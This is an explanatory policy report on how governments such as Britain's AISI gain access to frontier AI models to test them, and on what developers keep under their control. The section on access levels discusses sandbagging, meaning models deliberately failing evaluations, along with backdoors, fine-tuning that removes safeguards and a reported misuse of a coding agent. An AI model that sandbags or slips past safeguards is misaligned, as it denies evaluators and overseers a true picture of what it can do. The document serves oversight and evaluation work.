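# Access deals for frontier AI: how governments build expertise and what developers keep under their control

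## What governments want to learn and what developers want to keep

Under an access agreement, which is usually voluntary, a company that builds frontier AI models (the developer) lets a government body test or study them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials in Britain, the United States and the European Union have sought access because they want warning of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also want their own staff to understand the technology without relying on developers' claims. Developers limit their cooperation because access can expose trade secrets and files that a thief or hostile state would want. It can also give governments influence over decisions about release and use that the company wants to make itself.

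Some of these agreements are memorandums of understanding, signed statements of intended cooperation that normally create no legal duty. Much of the work is pre-release testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the developer offers it to customers. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does this testing. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By September 2026, its recruitment page, *Careers at CAISSI*, spelled the acronym with a second S. The European Union's cybersecurity agency is ENISA.

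### Why officials start behind

Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive total pay of twice the cap that applies to the vast majority of US government workers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that keeping hundreds of specialists on the federal payroll at competitive salaries would cost too much, and explores ways to bring them in temporarily during a crisis.

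Computing power is similarly concentrated. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) puts the American share of the world's total at 74.4 per cent, and the private share of the American total at almost 94 per cent. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Companies that own chips don't necessarily train frontier models on them, and Epoch AI also estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world total. A government with money could rent some of the rest, but it would still need to know what to run on it.

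Governments also want results that developers do not publish. Industry now makes over 90 per cent of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from the same study that 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. Wan (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that developers' average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Part of that fall may reflect changes to the index, since the 2025 edition added new indicators and graded several companies for the first time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Regulators have no independent way to find out what those systems are. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*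 (2026) describes current rules as circular, because an agency needs facts about a model's training and abilities to establish that the law covers the model, but cannot demand those facts until it has established this.

### Four kinds of state expertise

State expertise is the ability of a government's own staff to test, interpret and anticipate advanced AI without relying on the developer's account. It has at least four components, and an agency may be strong in only one.

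Most of the attention goes to measuring what a model can do. This takes more than scoring its answers, because performance depends on the surrounding software that lets the model use tools. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that testers must experiment with that software to see the most a model can do.

Governments want to know how developers train models and where the next ones are heading, as well as what a new model can do. An early British proposal, GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, distinguished these two kinds of information. Developers would report capability evaluations, which help officials assess a new model's likely impact, and the computing power each model required, which gives some idea of the path of development.

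Governments also need to know how to use the models in their own work. According to NIST, one CAISI team evaluates AI systems in real workflows, including how much they raise productivity. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) gives a reason to keep some of this knowledge inside the state: when deployments are classified, it is difficult to assess whether governments all rely on the same few systems and so share those systems' weaknesses.

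The last component is the ability to judge a developer's safety claims. To check a company's claim that its filters stop users from getting help with a weapon, for example, an official must know which records to ask for and what a convincing test would look like. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes the same difficulty in legal disputes. It lists expertise among seven sources of imbalance between AI companies and the parties seeking evidence from them, because expertise affects whether a party can make targeted requests and rebut technical claims that a court might otherwise accept.

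A security check can supply one kind of knowledge about a model and little of the others. Suppose a check records only whether a model can take over a weakly defended company network without human help. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which means that anyone may download and run its weights (the numbers learned in training). The simulated network had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, whose weights their developers keep, did so six or seven times in ten. The check would record a pass for all of these models and miss the difference in how often they succeed.

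An official cannot work out from that tick how Moonshot trained the model, or whether its successor will succeed nine times in ten. The tick also doesn't help a ministry decide whether to let the model sort the ministry's security logs. It is nearly useless for judging safety claims, because AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with system-level safeguards off. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. A copy with some or all of them removed is called a reduced-safeguard version, and testers want one because it reveals a model's full ability. But the result doesn't show whether the safeguards ordinary customers get would have stopped the attack. A bare result can also mislead as a measure of ability. IFP observes that evaluators have to comb through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it reached the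 answer by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed.

### What developer control consists of

Developer control is the developer's power to decide who may use, inspect, change or copy its model, and when to release it. This depends mainly on control of the weights, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Developers guard the weights for both commercial and security reasons. Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and anyone who obtains a copy benefits from that investment without having made it. Theft is also hard to reverse. A thief can train the safeguards out, and NTIA's *Recommendations*, a 2024 document from the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, warned that once a capability appears in an open-weight model, it may be impossible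 to remove from circulation. Developers therefore prefer black-box access, in which testers send inputs and read outputs, to white-box access, in which testers can inspect or alter the weights and internal computations.

Safeguards are partly a commercial choice, because stronger ones may make a model less useful to paying customers. They are also easier to defeat when an attacker knows how they work, so developers have a fair reason to keep the details private. Versions with reduced safeguards are also risky, and developers have had trouble containing them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached Hugging Face's production systems while running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski blame inadequate containment and the decision to disable the safeguards, and they reject the popular claim that the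 models went rogue.

A developer's terms of use set out who can be a customer and for what purposes. They protect revenue and reputation and give the company grounds to close an account, but they do not stop someone determined to lie about their purpose. In 2025, a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations by presenting the work to the model as defensive security.

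Release dates matter because a developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. A staged release can also improve security by giving the owners of vulnerable software time to repair it. Trade secrets cover training data, methods and unreleased research. According to a Google memo leaked in 2023, AI laboratories had "no moat", meaning nothing fundamental to keep one from overtaking another. If that is right, much of any lead comes from unpublished methods, which would be as useful to a rival state as to a rival firm.

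Developers want a say in which findings are published and when, because an adverse test result can hurt sales and a detailed one can serve as instructions for an attack. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report its systems' capabilities publicly and to disclose how outside groups, including governments, had taken part in assessing risks. But when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it took three weeks to publish a brief model card and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation, according to Egan and colleagues. Sixty British parliamentarians were among those who protested.

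### The case for public expertise

The argument that governments should build their own knowledge of AI predates the agreements. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that states measure AI systems continuously, much as they measure inflation, because convening experts whenever a problem arose was too slow. Clark worked at Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the central work themselves because the results would fit policymakers' needs, the work would train public servants able to advise other departments, and the state would own tools it could reuse without relying on third parties.

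They said in a footnote that they were not seeking privileged access to companies' intellectual property. Governments would study only what an ordinary customer could buy. That limit was reasonable when the worries were about facial recognition and deepfakes already on the market. It is less suitable now that companies have their most capable systems for some time before anyone can buy them, and the access agreements exist largely to get around this limit.

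Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, deployments would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried, uninformed lawmaking, while private interests would fill the gap with measurements that suited them. In 2024 NTIA conceded that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks. Two years later, the government had to improvise when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both much better than their predecessors at autonomous cyberattacks. IFP describes a hastily assembled White House task force, an impromptu meeting with the heads of banks, and a federal cybersecurity agency that still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. IFP is campaigning for a larger CAISI budget, which gives it a reason to emphasize the government's lack of preparation, but the episode looks very like the surprise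 that Whittlestone and Clark forecast in 2021.

Egan and colleagues call the risks of AI "a public problem in private hands" and add points that the 2021 paper touched on only lightly. Companies have too little incentive to guard against harms to national security. They also lack the state's classified knowledge of nuclear, biological and cyber threats, which is needed to judge how much a given AI ability matters. And a defence ministry needs to know what AI can do in order to make good use of it.

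States that will never build a frontier model can also afford to build expertise. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and the staff to do it cost a country tens of millions of dollars a year, whereas training a single frontier model may cost more than a billion by 2027. Even so, IFP put CAISI's budget at about $15 million in 2026, well short of the $84 million it would need to carry out all its assigned tasks.

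### Three objections

Testers may come to depend on the firms they test. NIST describes CAISI's pre-release work as voluntary for the companies, and the centre is also industry's main point of contact in government, so it has reason to avoid antagonising them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a deeper concern. It uses a distinction from the sociology of science between interactional expertise, which lets an official converse credibly with developers, and contributory expertise, which comes from building the systems oneself. AI governance relies on interactional expertise, and the paper contends that this starts to become inadequate as systems grow more opaque. But a government without experts depends on developers even more. It can reduce that dependence by hiring people who have done frontier research, writing its own tests and studying models from several companies.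 These measures do not help if a developer declines to renew the arrangement, so dependence remains a serious concern wherever access is voluntary.

Sharing sensitive files with governments could lead to leaks, because every further copy is another target and government networks can be breached. But developers' own defences have been imperfect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company then met the third of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably thwart criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders. Belfield expected companies to need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top levels, so the state could help protect secrets as well as leak them. Much expertise also does not require the most sensitive material. An official can learn to use a model through an ordinary account,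 and can measure a good deal about it without access to the weights.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments will misuse what they learn. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the trigger was the discovery of a way round the safeguards, so the government seems to have quickly used knowledge of a model's weaknesses to control who could have it. The legal power already existed, though, and an ignorant government would probably use it worse. A government that could tell a dangerous ability from an alarming headline might have chosen a narrower measure. But technical skill does not prevent officials from using monitoring to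 gain a strategic edge over other countries, which Whittlestone and Clark themselves listed among its benefits. Published criteria and limits on the use of test results would do more to prevent misuse, but the department published no criteria in June.

Any access arrangement raises four questions. Did the government receive a customer account, a version of the model with reduced safeguards, documents, or weights? What did its staff learn from it, and what kind of knowledge was that? What did the developer keep? Who could change or end the arrangement, the developer, the government that signed it, or the developer's home government (that of the country where the developer is based)?

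## What each level of access teaches and exposes

An access agreement may give a government little more than a customer account (black-box access), or it may let government staff examine the numbers inside the model (white-box access). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the known outside audits of leading proprietary models and found that nearly all had relied on black-box access and a few documents. The paper also describes several levels of grey-box access between the two, and outside-the-box access, which covers code, data and records of how the developer built the model.

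*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, builds on that scheme. It adds model versions with reduced safeguards, the model's written reasoning, a graded list of the information a developer might share, and the time testers get.

### From a customer account to the weights

With an ordinary account, a tester can find out what customers can get from a model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this level of access as the minimum for a useful audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself, whatever its internal design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But no finite number of prompts can rule out failures the tester hasn't found. Query limits can also leave the tester with too few results to be statistically meaningful. And if the model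 is already on sale, the test comes too late to affect the release.

Refusals make the results even harder to interpret. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 hacking tasks, and it succeeds at 5, fails 25 and refuses 70. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if it would have failed every task it refused, to 75 per cent, if it would have succeeded at all of them. The model succeeded at one in six of the 30 tasks it attempted, but that is a fair estimate of its overall rate only if the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest. They may well not have been, since a model is more likely to refuse the requests that look most dangerous.

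If the developer supplies a reduced-safeguard version that succeeds in 38 of the same tasks, fails in 58 and refuses 4, the range shrinks to between 38 and 42 per cent. With only 100 tasks, chance could still move the figure by about ten points either way. Testers use the term "helpful-only model" for a version without the training to refuse. Supplying one creates a new risk for the developer, because the tester, or anyone who steals the tester's password, then has a model that will help with a cyberattack.

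The tester still does not know why the model failed 58 times. The model may lack the skill, or the tester may have prompted it badly. The model may also be capable of the task but failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The 75 per cent ceiling in the original test has the same weakness. If some of those 25 failures were deliberate, the true rate could be above 75 per cent.

Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and reading that raw text is a fairly easy way to look for the cause of a poor result. It may show that the model misread the question, gave up early or deliberately answered badly. Charnock and colleagues say that it can help testers tell apparent underperformance from a real limit. If the text shows no sign of deliberate underperformance, though, that is only weak evidence that there was none. Casper and colleagues pointed out that language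 models' explanations of their answers tend not to match how the models reached those answers. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold the raw text, because a rival could use it to train a competing model.

Testers who are allowed to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, can run a stronger test. If they train it on a few worked solutions and its score on similar tasks jumps from 38 to 80 per cent, the model probably had the ability already, because a few examples are rarely enough to teach a hard skill from nothing. If a serious effort at training hardly raises the score, the model more likely lacks the ability. Neither result is proof, since the training may have taught the model something new in the first case, and the testers may have trained it badly in the second.

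Fine-tuning also shows how easily someone else could remove a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. They class fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and reserve "white-box" for testers who can also redefine what the training rewards.

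Grey-box access also includes the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities let a tester estimate a success rate from fewer attempts, because one run shows how likely the model was to have answered differently. They can also reveal trade secrets, since researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and design. The tester's fine-tuning data is also sensitive because, if leaked, it can show others how to remove the model's safeguards.

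Testers who can inspect a model's weights and internal computations can calculate how each small change to an input makes a harmful answer more or less likely, and use this to find an attack instead of guessing at prompts. They can also alter the model's internal state directly, which may bring out behaviour that no prompt they thought of would trigger. One example is a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, which is very hard to find without looking inside the model, even with the full training data.

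Inspection can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which this did not happen. A tester with access to the internals can train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, and so can't be adjusting its answers to them. In the hacking example, a tester could look for signs that the model had represented a correct solution before giving a wrong answer.

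These methods are immature, and testers can't yet use them to determine whether a frontier model is sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues surveyed published techniques, many of them developed on open-weight models, and did not compare testers with different levels of access to the same frontier model. The case for deeper access is strong in principle, but it doesn't rest on a measured gain in accuracy. The risk to the developer is clearer, since a tester who can read the weights could copy them unless something prevents it.

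Even the weights don't show why the developer made its choices or what it plans next. For that, testers need documents and conversations with the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues divide the documents into training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures, with three degrees of disclosure for each. For test results, the lowest degree may be a yes or no. OpenAI, for instance, told the testing organisation METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The highest degree includes full reports and transcripts, which could show a tester whether a low score reflected a real limit of the model or a poor test.

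This level of access builds the most state expertise, because it shows officials how a developer works as well as what it has made. According to Casper and colleagues, finding the right settings to fine-tune a model can take weeks or months, and a tester who has the developer's code can skip most of that work. But a document is only the developer's account until someone tests it against the model. The developer also risks exposing its methods, because people can remember what they saw, and a tester who works with several companies may pass on know-how without meaning to.

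Testers have often had very little time for this work. AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests, so extra documents may go unread. Developers complain about long tests, which tie up staff and can delay a launch.

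### The Access–Risk Matrix

The fullest account of the developer's risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, present a grid that they call the Access–Risk Matrix. Each row is something a developer might open to a tester, from queries and answers to the computers that run the model. Each column is something that could go wrong. Seven of these are security risks:

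- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer made it
- manipulation of the model itself
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

The eighth column is weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, which can result from any of the others.

A rating of high means that this kind of access is a primary mechanism for the threat, which would be much harder to carry out without it. Medium means that the access meaningfully helps, and low that its contribution is indirect or limited. Part of the matrix looks like this, with a dash where there is no rating:

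| What the tester gets | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safeguard bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

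Black-box access, which only lets users query a model, still carries risks. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of bypassing safeguards as high even at this level, because a patient user can learn from the pattern of refusals. Queries also allow a form of theft called distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this by sending huge numbers of automated queries to OpenAI's models. Across all the columns, Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access.

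The matrix came out of three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The workshops and separate consultations involved 39 experts, including engineers from frontier developers, outside testers, cybersecurity specialists and people from government and civil society. Participants commented on drafts between sessions, and reviewers read the paper in early 2026. The ratings combine the experts' judgement with academic research and reported incidents.

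The paper lists technical, procedural and contractual protections for most of the risks and names who should provide them. To prevent access from outlasting its purpose, for example, the developer would issue credentials that expire automatically, and both sides would check regularly for dormant accounts. The developer is responsible for every technical control, and both sides share responsibility for almost everything else. The list has no entry for manipulation of the model, which is odd because the matrix presents the power to change the model as very dangerous. However, a proposal to confine fine-tuning to an isolated environment would help.

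Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. A high rating means that this kind of access would be central to an incident, not that the incident is likely. The matrix has no column for what a tester learns, so readers cannot use it to judge whether a risk is worth taking. Google supported the project, and frontier developers took part in the workshops, which may have made the developers' worries more prominent. The paper covers only closed models and leaves out access by government regulators. A state agency may have better defences than a small testing firm, but foreign spies want its files more, and it has legal powers over the developer that a contractor lacks. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* therefore separates access by governments from access by independent testers and by the people who defend computer networks.

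Giving approved outsiders access to models has led to leaks. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In April 2026, according to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Meta's leak was the worse kind because the researchers had their own copies, which Meta could not take back.

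### Looking without taking a copy

Most proposals for deeper access therefore keep the model on the developer's computers. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, suggested giving researchers the minimum access their work required through a controlled interface. Casper and colleagues went further and proposed "de facto white-box access", in which testers can run any procedure on the model's internals but cannot copy its weights. In one version, testers write and debug their tests on a mock model they can fully access, then send them to run on the real one.

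The difficulty is deciding what the interface may return. A small subset of the weights would probably be of little use to a thief, but someone might be able to use some of the model's intermediate calculations to reconstruct the weights that produced them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and having someone else rule on it. Encryption and secure hardware might eventually reduce the need for such rulings by letting testers run calculations on data they can't see, but Charnock and colleagues consider these tools still too slow for very large computations.

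A secure room is cruder but more flexible. Testers go to the developer's premises, work on its machines and leave without any files. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, with the International Atomic Energy Agency employing more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit facilities in person. The drawbacks are cost, travel and the developer's control of the building. A government can avoid that control by hosting the weights itself, as American nuclear weapons laboratories have done, but then the developer has to trust the government's security.

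Developers also want logs of what testers do, so that they can spot anyone extracting more than the job requires. But a government's questions about nuclear or biological weapons may reveal what it knows or fears, and a developer that has seen the test in the logs can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem. An agreement could restrict the logs to a small security team and forbid their use in training, though the government would have trouble checking that the company complied.

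Screening reduces the danger from testers themselves. Governments already have security clearances, but getting one can take months, and requiring one shrinks the small pool of qualified people. Casper and colleagues doubt that auditors are the main threat to trade secrets, since developers regularly try to hire one another's researchers.

Limits on publication protect both trade secrets and the public. Testers may sign non-disclosure agreements, remove dangerous details from their reports, or give the developer time to repair a flaw before announcing it. Hurel and colleagues would also require testers to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. Limits on publication go too far when they prevent testers from disclosing how they did the test. Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had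 and which methods they used. A government's finding of "no serious risk" is weak evidence if its testers had only a week of black-box queries.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei's source code

Britain tried many of these arrangements on a telecoms supplier before frontier models existed. In November 2010 Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the staff, who numbered 38 by the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products fell within the scheme. The head of the NCSC chaired the centre's oversight board, set up in 2014, and a senior Huawei executive was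 deputy chair. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, British security teams and Huawei's headquarters both had to approve it.

Officials learned a great deal under these conditions. In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019). The NCSC concluded that the defects came from poor engineering, not Chinese state interference. It also learned enough to judge Huawei's promises. Huawei had rejected a 2016 report from the centre about disorder in how the company assembled its software, but later work showed that the problems were real and ran across its product lines. When Huawei offered $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, the NCSC was unimpressed because the company had not specified what the money would pay for.

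The centre found it much harder to show that the code in Banbury was the code in the phone network. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into a binary, the program that runs on the equipment. Reading the source code gives reliable knowledge of the product only if that code produced that binary. To check, the centre had to build the product itself and compare its binary with the one Huawei had shipped.

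It first tried in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code, as the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) explained. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it over the following year. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, which meant the inspectors had spent years reading incomplete versions.

Having the full code did not solve the problem, because Huawei's build process did not reliably turn the same source into the same binary. Its build machines held leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different output from identical input. When the HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018, engineers had made the build repeatable for only one product, in a version that no British phone company could use. The board said it could offer "only limited assurance" until the work was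 complete. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, but each was still a special project because Huawei's normal process did not produce matching builds. Britain's four operators were also running five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one.

People who test AI models face a similar problem. A developer may keep changing a model during a long evaluation, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the version tested may differ too much from the one released. A digital fingerprint of the weights could show that two copies are identical, but not that the filters and instructions around them are the same. When everything runs on the developer's servers, the tester largely has to take the developer's word for it.

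Huawei's ownership seems to have done less damage than one might expect. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, and the board was always satisfied. The centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 it withheld details of one nationally significant flaw from Huawei while Britain dealt with it. There were lapses. Huawei received three reports that year, all on low-impact issues, before the British recipients did. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) notes that a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine the following year, and insists that the choice must be the NCSC's alone.

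The most serious disruption came from the United States, which placed Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and soon added Huawei's British subsidiary. The list restricts exports to the companies named on it. The centre belonged to the subsidiary, so it had trouble obtaining some of its own testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list. By then, further American restrictions had made the NCSC doubt that it could still vouch for certain Huawei products, and it had advised phone companies to stop buying them. TelcoTitans reports that Britain's technology department has since ended the oversight committee, although Huawei equipment remains in British networks.

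## Britain's AI Security Institute and its agreements with developers

Huawei had a commercial reason to open its source code, because British phone companies were its customers and the government could advise them to stop buying. The developers of frontier models faced no such pressure when Britain started asking to test their systems in 2023. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 carried by The Star, traces the AI Security Institute (AISI) to a Downing Street meeting that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of AI's progress surprised even them. The government first set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November 2023 Sunak announced the institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. AISI is part of the Department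 for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no regulatory powers.

In January 2026 AISI still described its mission as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of advanced AI". Unlike a regulator, which succeeds if companies obey the rules, AISI would by this wording succeed if officials understood the technology better, even if no company changed what it does. AISI says on its recruitment page that governments cannot act responsibly on AI without technical expertise close at hand. By July it had narrowed the wording to a "scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", although its researchers have also studied productivity and the labour market.

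### Staff, money and computers

AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 by mid-2026. Several of its leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving, its longtime chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic. After joining, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest.

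Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is high for the civil service, but The Star reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, often for what some called a government "tour of duty". AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. However, by November 2026 its recruitment page listed both Irving and Yarin Gal, once the research director, as former staff, and advertised no technical vacancies.

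AISI receives £66 million a year (about $88 million), roughly six times IFP's figure for CAISI. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power and over £15 million for research grants. The computers are most useful for open-weight models and for AISI's own experiments, because AISI can't run a closed model on them unless the developer hands over the weights.

### What the four agreements contain

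AISI was testing models before any of its current memoranda existed. In November and December 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) dates Google DeepMind's cooperation on testing to November 2023. For these three companies, the memoranda mostly add other kinds of cooperation to testing that had already begun, and they are a poor guide to what AISI receives.

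Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) in February 2025. It sets out a plan to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. Only one clause deals with AISI, which will continue its research with Anthropic on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The final section lists areas to explore later: science, the supply chain for advanced AI, support for startups, and the use of Anthropic's Economic Index, which contains data on how people use its models. AISI could not get such data by testing a model. DSIT has since acted on the public-service plan by choosing Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for the GOV.UK website, starting with help for people looking for work.

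DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is more tentative. Its section on technical information commits both sides to working together to understand capabilities and security risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, efforts to spread knowledge of AI across government, safety research and the development of safeguards. The memorandum does not commit OpenAI to supplying a model. Its other sections cover AI in public services and small businesses, and OpenAI's possible participation in AI Growth Zones, the areas where the government wants data centres built.

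DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) is the most specific of the agreements about access. Its section on public services includes a possible version of the company's Gemini model for government departments and another based on England's national curriculum. The section on science gives British researchers priority access to several of the company's scientific tools and supports automated laboratories. In the section on security, the company promises AISI "priority technical access" to frontier models, joint research and an exchange of technical information. The company will also explore ways to use AI to strengthen the country's cyber defences.

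The agreement with Microsoft dates from May 2026. Microsoft announced it alongside an American agreement in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which says the two include tests of Microsoft's frontier models and safeguards. The British agreement covers research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* is a few sentences long and gives no terms.

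| Company | Security testing | Information exchange | Joint research | Economic and public-service cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not mentioned | Data on how people use its models | Capabilities and security risks | Online government services, science, startups, supply chain |
| OpenAI | Not mentioned | A possible new programme | Possible safety research | Public services, small businesses, infrastructure |
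| Google DeepMind | Priority technical access, with no mention of testing | Capabilities, signs of accelerating progress, economic effects, security risks | Safety, security and the resilience of society | Government and school versions of Gemini, laboratories, scientific tools |
| Microsoft | Frontier models and safeguards | None announced | Evaluation methods, effects of chatbots on users | None announced |

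### "Priority technical access"

The Google DeepMind memorandum does not define this phrase. "Priority" might mean that AISI gets a model before customers do, that it gets one before other outside testers, or only that its requests for engineers' time are handled first. "Technical" suggests something better than an ordinary account, but that could be anything from a higher query limit to a secure room where testers inspect the weights. The sentence also links the access to joint research. The word "testing" does not appear in this memorandum or in those with Anthropic and OpenAI.

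The exchange of information is to include "indicators of accelerating AI progress". No other British text comes as close to promising information about where the next models are heading. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the developer will see it first. Useful indicators might include the share of research tasks that the company's models complete without help, or how fast the computing power needed for a given result is falling. Testing a finished model would reveal neither. But the memorandum doesn't list the indicators or set a schedule, so the company can decide what to send and how often. Officials will also have trouble checking any reassuring figures they receive.

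The memorandum lasts for 36 months. DSIT's counterparty is Google LLC, an American company based in Mountain View, California, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

All three published memoranda are voluntary and create no legal duties. They do not cover model weights, versions with reduced safeguards, or how many days before release AISI should receive a model. They also do not settle who may publish the results or who is responsible if a test causes harm. Google DeepMind's memorandum has a rule on handling data, but it concerns privacy, not model security. Each memorandum leaves any binding agreements unaffected, so firmer terms may exist in unpublished contracts. If no such contracts exist, any of the companies could stop cooperating without breaking the law.

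Google DeepMind and AISI announced a separate memorandum on research on the same day as the wider one. Isaac and Larter, who both work for the company, write that it covers joint publications and the sharing of proprietary models, data and ideas. The research topics are how to monitor a model's written reasoning and AI's effects on wellbeing and the labour market.

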